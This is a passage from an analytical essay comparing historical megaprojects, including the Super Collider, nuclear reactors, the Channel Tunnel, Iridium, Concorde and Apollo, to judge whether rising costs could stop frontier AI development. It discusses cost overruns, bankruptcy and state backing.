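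The United States could also have joined the Large Hadron Collider, which the European laboratory CERN was planning. Webre estimated that joining would cost between $0.6 billion and $1 billion in 1988 prices. The Texas machine would have cost the federal government about $6 billion more. It would have had a much wider energy range and, in his judgment, less technical risk, but he thought either machine would have more than enough energy to study what physicists were looking for.

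Many physicists thought the range was essential because nobody knew how heavy the Higgs boson was. Still, stopping was at least defensible on these numbers. The Large Hadron Collider later found the particle while running at about half its design energy, but Congress could not have known this in advance.

### How much of the cancellation cost can explain

*Looking Back* (1993), published by the American Institute of Physics days after the decision, gives nine reasons for the cancellation and puts the escalating cost first. Physics Today likewise calls the $11 billion price the main reason for most members of Congress. Several of the other reasons in *Looking Back* are also partly about cost. The lack of foreign money meant a larger federal bill, and the complaints about management were largely that nobody could produce reliable accounts.

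The votes give a rough test of this explanation. Between the votes of 1991 and 1992, the official estimate stayed at $8.25 billion, yet the share of the House against the collider rose from 40 to 56 percent. The share rose another 9 points after GAO published its figure of more than $11 billion. The House had turned against the project before this last increase, so members were clearly reacting to something besides the estimate. Cost may still have played a part, because members may not have believed the official number and the hope of Japanese money was fading.

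The money already spent did not save the collider either. GAO's *Concerns About the Superconducting Super Collider* (April 1992) predicted that continued funding would become more likely as the investment grew, even if costs rose. The House voted to cancel the project within months, and did so again by a wider margin the next year, after the government had spent more.

One change was in the politics of the federal deficit, then around $300 billion a year. The physicist Steven Weinberg, who lobbied dozens of legislators, told Physics Today that many of them "needed a symbolic act of budget cutting." Cancelling the collider saved little at first. The president had asked for $640 million to build it in 1994, about 0.2 percent of the deficit, and Congress appropriated the same amount to shut it down.

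The House members first elected in 1992 made less difference than people thought at the time. AIP reports that 81 of the 113 freshmen who took part in the key October vote opposed the collider. Without the freshmen's votes, the collider would still have lost by 201 to 111.

Poor management gave opponents something easy to attack. Time reported that investigators had found spending on lavish parties and $56,000 worth of potted plants at the collider's offices. AIP quotes a senator who supported the project as saying that such spending was about the only part of the programme that members of Congress could understand. AIP also notes that few of them disputed the science, and one leading opponent called it good science that the country couldn't afford.

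Riordan thinks the main trouble was that the collider was too large and expensive for one country to pursue. He argues that its sponsors had made it hard to share with other countries by presenting it from the start as a way to restore American leadership. Building on empty land in Texas instead of beside an existing laboratory added about $2 billion, by his estimate. It also meant hiring engineers from the defence industry, who clashed with the physicists. He believes that a collider with half the energy, or a billion-dollar extension of an existing one, would probably have survived.

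That is plausible, but nobody can test it, and size alone can't be the explanation, because the same House spared the space station, which was more expensive. Riordan's argument works better as a claim about size relative to political support. A few thousand particle physicists had too little influence to defend such a large budget item every year. If the collider's cost hadn't risen, there would probably have been no serious attempt to cancel it. But whether such an attempt succeeded depended on who else wanted the project, as the space station's survival suggests.

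### The space station survived by one vote

The House voted 216–215 to keep the space station on June 23, 1993, the day before it voted to end the collider. Los Angeles Times' *House OKs Space Station by 1 Vote* (1993) traces the station's estimated cost from $8 billion in 1984 to more than $35 billion, before President Clinton chose a smaller design at about $25 billion. SpacePolicyOnline's *Rep. John Lewis, Space Station Savior, Passes Away* (2020) reports that NASA had by then spent about $11 billion without building any flight hardware. The station's record on cost was worse than the collider's, yet at least 66 of the members who voted to keep the station did not vote to keep the collider.

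Jobs are the usual explanation for why a project is spared. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported one opponent's complaint that NASA had placed space station contracts in a majority of congressional districts. The collider's managers boasted of 20,000 orders in 46 states, but these came to nearly $800 million, or about $40,000 each, too little for most legislators to notice. The June vote on the station only partly supports this explanation. Members from Alabama, Florida and Texas, where much of the station work was done, backed it almost unanimously. But 18 of California's 52 members voted to kill it, including one who said that many station workers lived in his district.

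The White House also worked much harder for the station. Vice President Gore went to the Capitol to lobby, and NASA's administrator made more than 100 calls in 36 hours. For the collider, Clinton and the energy secretary sent letters, but Physics Today reports that they made no phone calls and offered no concessions. One reason may have been that the administration hoped to bring Russia into the station, where Europe, Canada and Japan were already partners. Cooperation with Russia gave the station a new purpose after the Cold War, whose end had removed one of the reasons for building the collider.

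A one-vote margin is weak evidence for any particular cause, since each of these things could have tipped it. A forecaster who simply counts the station as a survivor also overstates how safe it was at the time. Its support then grew, and the House kept it by 24 votes five days later and by 123 votes in 1994. AIP's *House Votes to Approve Space Station Funding by Huge Margin* (1994) attributes the 1994 result to the redesign, lower costs and the agreement with Russia.

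### The Large Hadron Collider and the Webb telescope

CERN avoided most of the collider's problems by starting smaller. It had already dug a 27-kilometre tunnel for an earlier machine. Riordan (2023) points out in *Could a different approach have saved the Superconducting Super Collider?* that physicists were doing research in that tunnel from 1989 while engineers were still developing magnets for the next machine. The Texas project had to dig its tunnel and develop its magnets at the same time, and would have produced no results until both were ready.

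The cost of the Large Hadron Collider still rose by more than half. The usual figure of 4.3 billion Swiss francs leaves out labour and the old tunnel, and Riordan puts the total, with labour and contributions in kind, at close to $10 billion. That isn't much less than the Texas machine's $11 billion, although the two sums are in different years' money. The two projects differed in how they were financed. More than 20 nations had committed to the CERN collider before CERN approved it in 1996. A council of member governments, which generally works by consensus, dealt with a large overrun in 2001, and the project never faced an annual vote in a national legislature. Science ministers could also withhold approval until they were satisfied about the effect on other research. American scientists who feared for their own budgets could only complain in public, and their complaints helped to divide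 the Texas collider's supporters.

The James Webb Space Telescope is a closer match, because it depended on Congress for money every year. NASA's cost estimate rose from about $5 billion in 2009 to $8.8 billion in 2011, and in July 2011 House appropriators proposed cancelling the telescope, blaming the overrun and poor management. NASA had spent more than $3 billion and still needed over $5 billion, about as much as the whole telescope was supposed to cost two years earlier. The collider had been in much the same position when Congress stopped it. But the telescope's mirrors were largely finished, Europe and Canada were supplying instruments, and the senator in charge of NASA's budget represented Maryland, where the agency managed the work. Congress restored the money that November and capped development costs at $8 billion. NASA later exceeded the cap, but Congress let the project continue,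 and the telescope launched in December 2021.

| Project | Growth in estimate | State of the work | Foreign partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting Super Collider (cancelled) | $5.3 billion to over $11 billion | Over 80% still to build | Almost no money received |
| Space station | $8 billion to over $35 billion, then cut to about $25 billion | No flight hardware | Europe, Canada and Japan, with Russia in prospect |
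| Large Hadron Collider | 2.8 billion to 4.3 billion Swiss francs | Tunnel already in place | Over 20 nations committed before approval |
| James Webb telescope | $5 billion to $8.8 billion | Mirrors largely finished | Europe and Canada |

Unlike the cancelled collider, the other three projects had committed foreign partners. Partners reduce the sponsor's remaining cost and make withdrawal embarrassing abroad. The size of the cost increase and the stage of completion don't distinguish the collider from the other three, because the station had a larger increase and was less complete. But four cases can't establish a cause, and governments may prefer to join projects that already look likely to survive.

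Stage of completion still matters for frontier AI, because so much of the cost always lies ahead. If the largest training run costs 3.5 times as much each year, as Epoch AI estimates, the next one will cost 2.5 times as much as all the earlier record runs combined. Attachment to past spending might lead a developer to finish a half-built data centre, but it is a weak reason to expect anyone to pay for a much larger generation of models. A better reason is that developers can lower the remaining bill by training their next model partly on chips and sites they already own, much as CERN put its new machine in an old tunnel.

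## When private investors lose their money

Frontier AI relies mostly on private investors, who expect a financial return that taxpayers never expected from the Superconducting Super Collider. If the return doesn't come, the investors, the asset and the technology can each fail separately. Investors fail when they get back less than they put in. An asset fails when nobody uses it, because the builders never finished it or the owner shut it down early. A technology fails when nobody builds any more of it. A bankruptcy shows only that the investors failed, and cost will stop frontier AI only if the technology fails too.

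### Nuclear power in the United States

Nuclear power is the strongest historical case that cost can stop a technology, because US utilities stopped ordering reactors for about three decades. Its records are also unusually good. The US Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003* counts every commercial reactor ordered in the country since 1953, including the abandoned ones, which the samples of finished projects leave out.

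| Period | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Full-power licences issued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–1964 | 22 | 0 | 14 |
| 1965–1974 | 224 | 16 | 50 |
| 1975–1978 | 13 | 37 | 17 |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 | 51 |
| Total | 259 | 124 | 132 |

Utilities cancelled 48 percent of all the reactors ordered, and three others were still unfinished in 2003. But a utility that has only placed an order can back out fairly cheaply, and the cancellation rate was much lower for reactors already under construction. The Congressional Budget Office's *Federal Loan Guarantees for the Construction of Nuclear Power Plants* (2011) lists 172 such reactors, of which utilities cancelled 40, or 23 percent. Even so, utilities had spent an estimated $10 billion on scrapped projects by 1983, according to POWER, a trade magazine.

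Construction costs rose sharply over the same period. The Energy Information Administration's *An Analysis of Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs* (1986) covers 75 reactors begun between 1966 and 1977. Those begun in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt of capacity, and those begun in 1974–75 cost about $3,100, in 1982 dollars including interest. The Congressional Budget Office's *Nuclear Power's Role in Generating Electricity* (2008) compares these costs, without interest, with the utilities' original estimates and reports an average overrun of 207 percent. The estimates roughly doubled between the 1966–67 and 1974–75 reactors, while actual costs without interest nearly quadrupled. The comparison includes only reactors that utilities finished.

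### Why the orders stopped

Demand for electricity kept growing in the 1970s, but much more slowly than utilities had planned for. The energy researchers Koomey and Hultman show in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause ...?* (2011) that consumption grew about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s and about 3 percent a year by the end of the decade. A utility that expects 7 percent growth plans to almost double its supply in ten years, which is about how long a reactor took to build. At 3 percent it needs only a third more, so about two thirds of the planned expansion is unnecessary. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than their customers need at peak demand, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more.

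The timing fits this explanation well. Utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, the year of the Arab oil embargo, and only 4 in 1975. Rising costs made things worse, but a utility with customers waiting for the power might have absorbed them.

The effect of interest rates is harder to judge. Koomey and Hultman point out that rates peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, a heavy burden on a plant that earns nothing for a decade. But inflation was high too, and the Energy Information Administration's 1986 study found that the real interest rate, after inflation, was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. The agency attributed about three quarters of the cost increase to the greater quantities of labour, materials and equipment that went into each plant, and only about a quarter to interest, longer construction times and rises in the relative prices of labour and materials.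 Real rates were high after 1981, but orders had already ended by then, so they mainly hurt utilities with half-built reactors.

Regulation was one reason why plants needed more labour and materials. *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks down the cost of one common reactor design. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72 percent of the increase between 1976 and 1987. New safety rules contributed to this, partly by forcing engineers to redesign plants during construction. Many utilities had made themselves vulnerable to such changes by starting construction with as little as 10 percent of the design complete, according to Koomey and Hultman.

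Eash-Gates and colleagues also found that costs rose within each of four standard designs as utilities built more plants. In three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. This is evidence against the idea that repetition lowers costs, although crews assembled each plant on its own site and no two were identical, whereas solar panels and server racks are made in factories.

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Many people blame the accident for the end of the US nuclear industry, but Koomey and Hultman note that about 40 percent of all cancellations came before it. The official count is similar, with 53 of 124 cancellations by the end of 1978. Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue the opposite in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*, noting that utilities cancelled 32 reactors under construction between 1980 and 1984, compared with only 3 before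 the accident. By comparing the United States with a weighted mix of other countries, they estimate that it could have had 200 more reactors today without the accident.

That estimate is hard to reconcile with the orders. Utilities had ordered only 13 reactors in the four years before the accident, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973. The accident better explains why they abandoned reactors already under construction. But utilities also faced excess capacity and rising real interest rates at the time, so the accident can't explain all of the rise in those cancellations.

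Researchers also disagree about whether nuclear plants inevitably get more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* summarises a 2016 study of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose far more in the United States than elsewhere and fell in South Korea, where a single utility designs, builds and owns the plants. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) objected in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"* that the study left out interest and ignored known problems with the French data. Defending their study in *Apples and oranges*, Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied that their critics had confused the trend in actual costs with the gap between estimates and final costs.

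Leaving out interest does make slow projects look cheaper than they were, but it can't easily explain why costs rose in one country and fell in another. A bigger weakness is that the South Korean figures may be wrong. Eash-Gates and colleagues note that hardly anyone has independently verified cost data from that country. If the figures are right, the US record shows what happened under one set of rules, companies and market conditions, and nuclear technology need not have become so expensive.

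### Who paid for the cancelled reactors

According to a study cited by the Congressional Budget Office, utilities cancelled 48 of 117 privately owned plants begun in the 1960s and 1970s, but bondholders lost money in only a few cases. Shareholders, taxpayers and electricity customers bore most of the losses.

The best-known default was by the Washington Public Power Supply System, a group of utilities that planned five reactors for $4 billion. It cancelled four of them after overruns of $19 billion. In 1983 it defaulted on $2.25 billion of bonds for two of the reactors, and bondholders eventually got back 10 to 40 cents on the dollar. The group never defaulted on the bonds for the other three reactors, because a federal power agency had agreed to cover them. The agency's customers had to pay $7 billion over 30 years for electricity they never received.

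In New York State, the Long Island Lighting Company finished its Shoreham reactor in 1984, but the plant never produced power commercially. The loss came to about $6 billion, and local customers paid most of it through a surcharge on their bills. The company's shares fell sharply, but its bondholders lost nothing.

Utilities could often recover part of a loss in this way because they were monopolies and state regulators let them raise prices. Peter Bradford, a former nuclear regulator whom Koomey and Hultman quote, argues that nuclear construction ended because a 1978 law created competitive power markets, in which investors bore the risk themselves. If that is right, losses are more likely to stop private investment when investors can't pass them on. AI companies have no captive customers, so their investors may react to losses sooner than the utilities did.

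Nuclear power in the United States therefore failed as a technology for several decades, in that nobody started building another plant. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA* reports no new construction starts between 1977 and 2013, when work began at the V.C. Summer and Vogtle sites. Other countries, including France and South Korea, kept building reactors during that time.

Most of the finished reactors remained productive assets. The number of operable reactors in the United States rose from 70 at the end of 1978 to 112 in 1990, as utilities completed those already under construction. Nuclear output nearly tripled after the last order, from 276 billion kilowatt-hours in 1978 to 780 billion in 2002, partly because operators learned to keep the plants running for more of the year. In March 2026 the country still had 94 working reactors, with an average age of about 44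 years, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Nuclear explained*. AI systems could likewise become much more useful for years after companies stopped building larger ones.

### The Channel Tunnel

Private shareholders and banks paid for the entire Channel Tunnel, the rail link between England and France. The company behind it, Eurotunnel, initially raised nearly £1 billion from shareholders and £5 billion in loans, according to TunnelTalk's *Channel Tunnel hindsight*. The Global Infrastructure Hub's *The Channel Tunnel* reports that the cost rose from an estimated £4.8 billion in 1985 to a final £9.5 billion. Adjusted for inflation, construction cost 80 percent more than forecast and financing cost 140 percent more, Flyvbjerg wrote for the Cato Institute.

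Eurotunnel's revenue was also only half its forecast. Anguera (2006), in *The Channel Tunnel*, found that the planners had correctly predicted the tunnel's share of cross-Channel traffic, but that total traffic was much lower than they expected. Eurotunnel won its share only by competing with the ferries on price, which reduced its income further.

The tunnel opened in 1994, and Eurotunnel soon couldn't pay its interest. *The Independent* reported that in a restructuring later that decade, lenders agreed to exchange £1 billion of debt for shares at once and another £1 billion for notes that could become shares. Eurotunnel still needed a second restructuring in 2007, which cut its debt from £6.18 billion to £2.84 billion, according to *Railway Gazette*. David Harris reported in *Commercial Motor* that the old shareholders would exchange all their shares for 13 percent of a new company, and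 that creditors could take shares for much of what they were still owed. Eurotunnel expected its yearly interest to start at about £140 million, down from £293 million in 2006.

Trains kept running through the Channel Tunnel while its investors lost money, and the company, now called Getlink, has the right to operate it until 2086. Engineers later built other long rail tunnels, including the even longer Gotthard Base Tunnel in Switzerland. But the Channel Tunnel may not have been worth building, even though people use it every day. Tunnels and Tunnelling reports that Anguera found its costs and benefits to the British economy to be about equal until he included the investors' losses, which in effect covered part of the cost of every passenger's journey. Including them brought the net value to about minus $18 billion.

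### Iridium and the fibre boom

Iridium is a network of 66 satellites that connects telephones almost anywhere on Earth. Motorola and its partners spent about $5 billion on it before service began in November 1998. The handsets cost about $3,000 and calls cost several dollars a minute. Ordinary mobile phones already worked in most places business travellers went, and few of them bought a satellite phone. Iridium filed for bankruptcy in August 1999.

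Motorola planned to steer Iridium's satellites into the atmosphere to burn up. Instead, in late 2000, investors led by Dan Colussy, a former airline executive, bought the network for $25 million, or half a cent for each dollar of the original cost. The Pentagon signed a two-year, $72 million contract with the new owners. The company later became profitable, replaced its satellites between 2017 and 2019 for about $3 billion, and now has more than two million subscribers.

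The original investors lost nearly everything, but the asset survived. Investors lost interest in large networks of low-orbit satellites, which set the technology back for a long time. Two rivals, Globalstar and ICO, also went bankrupt, and Teledesic, which had planned hundreds of satellites for internet access, gave up in 2002. SpaceX began launching its much larger Starlink network in 2019.

The fibre-optic boom was far larger. In the five years after Congress opened up the telecoms market in 1996, companies put more than $500 billion, mostly borrowed, into cables, switches and wireless networks. Some executives claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, when it was doubling about once a year. Engineers also found ways to send many more signals through each fibre, which made the glut worse. Better algorithms could similarly leave data centres with unused capacity if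 demand for AI didn't grow enough to fill it.

Global Crossing, which built a network of undersea and land cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002 with $12.4 billion of debt and assets that it valued at $22.4 billion. Its shareholders lost everything. A company owned by Singapore's government bought 61.5 percent of the business for $250 million, valuing the whole company at about $400 million. Level 3, another network operator, bought Global Crossing in 2011 for about $3 billion including debt and kept using the cables. Orders for new long-distance cable collapsed for several years after the crash, but internet traffic kept growing, and cheap capacity helped online video and other data-heavy services expand.

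### Why assets stay in use after a bankruptcy

If a company borrows *D* from investors to build an asset and promises them a yearly return of *i*, its yearly revenue must cover at least its running costs plus *iD*. Bankruptcy wipes out most or all of *D*. A new owner who pays *P* for the asset needs revenue to cover only the running costs plus *iP*. Since *P* can fall almost to zero, somebody should be willing to take over any asset that earns more than it costs to run.

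A 10 percent return on the $5 billion originally invested in Iridium would have required $500 million a year on top of running costs. The same return on the new owners' $25 million required only $2.5 million. The Pentagon's contract, worth $36 million a year, was far too small to rescue the original investors, but it did much to make the network viable for the new owners.

Eurotunnel reduced *D* by agreement with its lenders, without selling the tunnel. Suppose it had £200 million a year left after running costs. It couldn't have paid £293 million in interest, but it could comfortably have paid £140 million.

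This doesn't work for an unfinished asset, because the new owner still has to pay to finish building it. The Congressional Budget Office warns that lenders may recover very little if a nuclear project goes bankrupt during construction, and considerably more once the plant is operating. A half-built reactor has little value for any other purpose, though an owner occasionally finishes one much later. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federally owned utility, brought its Watts Bar 2 reactor into service in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*. A half-built data centre is easier to put to use, because its owner can open one hall at a time.

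Wiping out debt also can't save an asset that costs more to run than it earns. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island returned to service in 1985, but its owner shut it down in 2019 even though its licence ran until 2034. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and weak growth in electricity demand among the reasons for US reactor closures. Higher demand can reverse such a decision. In 2024 the owner, Constellation, announced it would restart the reactor to power Microsoft's data centres.

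If an asset wears out quickly, its revenue must also cover replacements, which the new owner has to buy at full price. Iridium's buyers were lucky that many of the first satellites, designed to last five to eight years, worked for almost twenty. This gave the company time to build a business that could pay for new ones. Fibre-optic cable lasts for decades, although the electronics at each end need replacing sooner.

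A data centre's building and grid connection can also last for decades, but AI chips have a much shorter useful life. At Alphabet, for example, most of the spending goes on computing equipment, which wears out fastest. Somebody who bought a bankrupt data centre cheaply could run it for a few years, but would then need a business that could pay for new chips.

Cheap second-hand chips would let developers keep running existing models and train others of a similar size. But record training runs keep getting more expensive, and someone would have to fund the next one soon after other investors had lost their money. Investors returned to fibre within several years because traffic kept growing until it used up the spare capacity. US utilities avoided new reactors for decades because demand had slowed and each new plant cost more than the last. A crash in AI investment would probably delay larger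 models for less time if AI use kept growing and the cost of providing it kept falling.

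## What state backing changed in past projects

Utilities began building reactors in the United States again in 2013, at V.C. Summer in South Carolina and Vogtle in Georgia. Both projects had some public support, but the owners of V.C. Summer gave up after four years, while Vogtle's owners finished. Similarly, Britain and France completed the supersonic airliner Concorde, while the United States abandoned its rival. Comparing such similar projects shows the effect of state backing more clearly than studying any one of them, though neither pair is a controlled experiment.

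### Two nuclear plants with the same reactor

Each plant was to get two AP1000 reactors, a new Westinghouse design. Westinghouse was also the main contractor and had promised a fixed price, so it bore most of the cost overruns until it filed for bankruptcy on March 29, 2017. The owners then had to decide whether to finish the plants at their own expense.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Rising Costs and Delays Doom New Nuclear Reactors in South Carolina* (2017), investor-owned South Carolina Electric & Gas (SCE&G) held 55 percent of V.C. Summer and state-owned Santee Cooper held 45 percent. Reuters reported that the two owners had spent more than $9 billion and completed less than 40 percent of the work.

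Santee Cooper originally expected its share to cost $5.12 billion and raised that estimate to $6.2 billion in 2016, according to Utility Dive (2017). After the bankruptcy, it calculated that the reactors would not be ready until 2024 and would cost its customers $11.4 billion in total, Fortune (2017) reported. If the owners had split the spending in proportion to their stakes, Santee Cooper had paid about $4 billion and still had more than $7 billion to pay. The remaining amount was more than its original estimate for its entire share, although the $11.4 billion may include interest that the earlier figures leave out.

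Toshiba, Westinghouse's Japanese parent, agreed on July 27 to pay the plant's two owners about $2.2 billion. Four days later, the owners abandoned the plant. World Nuclear News' *US nuclear construction project to be abandoned* (2017) reports that the state-owned partner withdrew first and SCE&G followed. Public ownership therefore did not obviously help keep the project going.

Vogtle's owners faced the same bankruptcy and chose to continue. Georgia's regulators approved the decision in December 2017. The reactors entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late, and cost more than $30 billion in total.

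| | V.C. Summer | Vogtle |
|---|---|---|
| Progress in mid-2017 | Under 40% | About 65% |
| Federal loan guarantees | None | $8.3 billion by 2015, $12 billion by 2019 |
| Customers paid during construction | Yes | Yes |
| Outcome | Abandoned in 2017 | Finished in 2024 |

The federal loan guarantees for the Vogtle plant are the clearest difference in state backing. The US Department of Energy's *Vogtle* puts them at up to $12 billion, divided among lead utility Georgia Power, a group of electricity cooperatives and a group of city utilities. A federal bank lends the money and the Energy Department guarantees the loans. The utilities pay a fee for the guarantees, according to World Nuclear News' *Issuance of Vogtle loan guarantees*, and they still owe the debt if they abandon the plant. So the guarantees protect the lender, and help the utilities only by making loans cheaper and easier to get.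 On $12 billion of debt, each percentage point off the interest rate saves $120 million a year.

That is useful but small next to a bill of more than $30 billion. Its timing may have mattered more. NucNet reported that the government announced the last $3.7 billion in 2017, the year of the bankruptcy, and completed the deal in March 2019. More than half of that was for the cooperatives and city utilities, which, unlike Georgia Power's parent company, could not raise money by selling shares.

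Both projects charged customers during construction, so those charges can't explain why only one plant survived. Georgia Power's customers had been paying for the reactors in their monthly bills since 2011, Michigan Public (2017) reported. In 2014 the company expected its share of Vogtle to cost $6.8 billion, including about $2 billion of financing costs that it would collect during construction, according to Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Georgia Power, DOE Finalize Vogtle Nuclear Project Loan Guarantees*. Paying interest as it falls due avoids further interest on the unpaid amount. A utility that borrows $1 billion at 6 percent and pays nothing for eight years owes $594 million in interest at the end. If customers pay the interest each year, they pay $480 million in total.

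In South Carolina these charges may even have made it easier to stop. A 2007 state law let a utility charge customers for a reactor while building it and, if regulators agreed, after abandoning it. The day after the decision to stop, SCE&G asked regulators to let it keep charging customers, according to ENR, a construction magazine. Shares in its parent company rose 4.2 percent that morning. Investors evidently preferred cancellation to completion, probably in part because they expected customers to bear much of the loss.

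Comparing the two projects suggests that federal guarantees helped, but the projects also differed in other ways. Industrial Info Resources put Vogtle at about 65 percent complete, so it had less left to pay for, though the two projects may have measured progress differently. The chairman of Georgia's utility regulator told Michigan Public that Georgia Power was in a better financial position because it had more customers to share the cost. Industrial Info Resources (2017) reported that another utility, Duke Energy, decided in August 2017 to cancel two AP1000 reactors it had planned but not yet started. The three outcomes are consistent with stage of completion having mattered most, but also with the guarantees having been decisive.

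### The treaty that kept Concorde going

Britain and France agreed to build a supersonic airliner on November 29, 1962. The minister responsible, Julian Amery, told Parliament that Britain's share of the development cost would be £75 million to £85 million, according to Hansard (1962), the official record. A member of his own party replied that the cost of one missile had risen from £1.5 million to £40 million, and that of another from £2.5 million to £50 million. Amery said his estimates were the most realistic he could get, and an opposition member responded that the earlier ones had been too.

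The Concorde agreement between Britain and France had no clause that made it expensive to leave, though people often say it did. Tony Benn, a minister who dealt with Concorde in two governments, remembered a "no-cancellation" clause that Britain had insisted on because it didn't trust France to continue, FlightGlobal reports. But the seven short articles of the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement regarding the Development and Production of a Civil Supersonic Transport Aircraft* (1963) require the two countries to share the work, spending and proceeds equally, and set no limit on the cost and no terms for leaving. A minister confirmed in Hansard (1973) that there was no break clause.

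This omission and the agreement's status as a treaty trapped Britain. A commercial contract would normally say what a party must pay to withdraw. Here nobody knew what Britain would owe, and France could ask the International Court to decide. *Trapped in a Loveless Marriage*, Sakade's study of the cabinet papers, reports that the attorney general warned the cabinet in July 1970 that damages might be anywhere from £40 million to £230 million. By September the cabinet's chief official had advised that any further spending would also be lost, even on the most favourable assumptions.

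Edward Heath's government continued anyway. It feared that breaking the treaty could mean paying damages and could lead France to obstruct Britain's negotiations to join the European Economic Community, which Britain wanted much more than the airliner.

In January 1973 Pan Am, the leading American international airline, gave up its options to buy Concorde, and other airlines soon did the same. A new Labour government considered leaving the project in 1974, and Benn published the figures in Hansard (1974). Stopping production would cost Britain about £80 million over four years, while completing 16 aircraft would cost £205 million to £245 million. The £80 million covered contracts, redundancy and unemployment pay, but Benn did not mention any damages Britain might owe France. On these figures, leaving was cheaper unless the damages exceeded £125 million to £165 million.

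That threshold falls inside the range the attorney general had given in 1970, so the figures alone could not show whether cancelling would have saved money. Historians also disagree. Johnman and Lynch (2002), in *A Treaty too Far?*, describe the official argument that cancellation would probably cost more than continuing. Sakade concludes that Britain would have saved money by paying the penalty. The government's figures left out the losses British Airways expected from flying the aircraft, which Sakade puts at £110 million over ten years. Counting those losses favours Sakade's conclusion because it raises the threshold to between £235 million and £275 million, just above the 1970 range, although inflation had raised that range as well.

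The chancellor, Denis Healey, thought the economic case for cancelling Concorde was overwhelming. But France refused to agree, and in July 1974 the two governments settled on building only 16 aircraft. Britain was able to limit its losses this way because a treaty can't easily bind a partner to more than it promised.

The cancellation of another British aircraft suggests what might have happened to Concorde without a treaty. The Labour government elected in 1964 wanted to cancel Concorde, and Benn blamed the treaty for preventing it from doing so. In April 1965 the same government cancelled the TSR-2, a supersonic military aircraft that Britain was building alone. The comparison isn't exact, because Britain could hope to buy a replacement for the TSR-2 from the United States, but the same ministers made both decisions within months of each other.

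### How Congress ended Boeing's airliner

President Kennedy announced an American supersonic airliner in June 1963, the day after Pan Am disclosed its options on Concorde. According to *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971* (Bugos, 1976), the government tried to limit its spending by capping its contribution at $750 million and requiring manufacturers to cover a quarter of the cost. Several manufacturers told officials within two weeks that they probably couldn't take part on those terms. By the time Boeing won the contract at the end of 1966, the government had agreed to pay 90 percent.

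Britain and France would both have preferred an American partner. The United States chose to develop its own aircraft because it wanted a faster and larger one, so it had no partner government to object when Congress lost interest.

The programme also depended on yearly funding. The Senate voted 52–41 in December 1970 to end it, but negotiators from the two chambers restored the money. The Senate then blocked their bill, and Congress funded the programme temporarily until the end of March, according to Eno Center for Transportation's *FY 1971 DOT Appropriations Act* (2023). On March 24, 1971, the Senate voted 51–46 against another $134 million for two prototypes. The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971) reported that the administration tried to revive the project in May and lost 58–37. Senators then voted 92–3 to compensate the manufacturers and airlines that had invested.

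The American supersonic transport would have cost less to cancel than Concorde. According to GAO, the U.S. government would have owed its contractors $54.2 million if it had cancelled in the late 1960s, mostly to refund their share of the costs. Britain feared that leaving Concorde would mean damages of between $96 million and $552 million, at the 1970 exchange rate.

Cost was only one reason for the vote. Boeing had to give up its original wing in 1968, and the new design was likely to make the sonic boom about 40 percent stronger. Bugos largely attributes the growth of public opposition, on environmental as well as economic grounds, to this change. Concorde faced the same complaints about noise and had a worse commercial outlook by 1974, when its only firm orders came from the two national airlines. The treaty, along with the French government's determination to finish the plane, best explains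 why Concorde survived.

### What Britain and France got for their money

Concorde's development cost a total of £1,126 million, according to the final accounts in Hansard (1981). This was about seven times the original estimate of £150 million to £170 million for Britain and France together, partly because of inflation. Another answer in Hansard (1981) puts the cost to the British public at £849 million net of receipts, or £2,007 million in 1979 prices.

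Only 14 Concordes carried passengers, seven for each national airline. No airline would buy the last five, and the governments handed them over for £1 or one franc each, according to *Concorde History*. The 16 production aircraft cost £654 million to build and sold for £278 million.

State backing got Concorde finished, but it could not create a market for more of the aircraft. In 1984 British Airways took over responsibility for supporting its Concordes and paid the government £16.5 million, partly for spare parts (Hansard, 1986). None of the revenue from flights had gone towards the development cost. Concorde flew until 2003, and no supersonic airliner has carried passengers since.

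### The Manhattan and Apollo programmes

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme, which landed astronauts on the Moon, are the usual examples of what a determined government can pay for. The Congressional Research Service report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* compares their costs.

| | Manhattan | Apollo |
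|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 |
| Cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Estimates of Apollo's cost vary widely. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts it at $25.8 billion, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overheads. It converts this to $309 billion in 2025 dollars using an index of aerospace costs, which have risen faster than general prices. NASA's total spending reached about 0.8 percent of GDP, according to Berg and Ho (2025) in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*. They calculate that half that share, 0.4 percent, would now be about $122 billion a year. The largest technology companies already plan to spend several times that amount in 2026.

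The Manhattan Project cost roughly 15 times its original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, before adjusting for inflation, partly because it produced two bomb fuels in case one failed. The overrun didn't put the project at risk, because the United States was at war and feared that Germany might build a bomb first. Most members of Congress also knew nothing about the project. The Secretary of War discouraged those who asked questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders in effect agreed to give the War Department whatever money it asked for.

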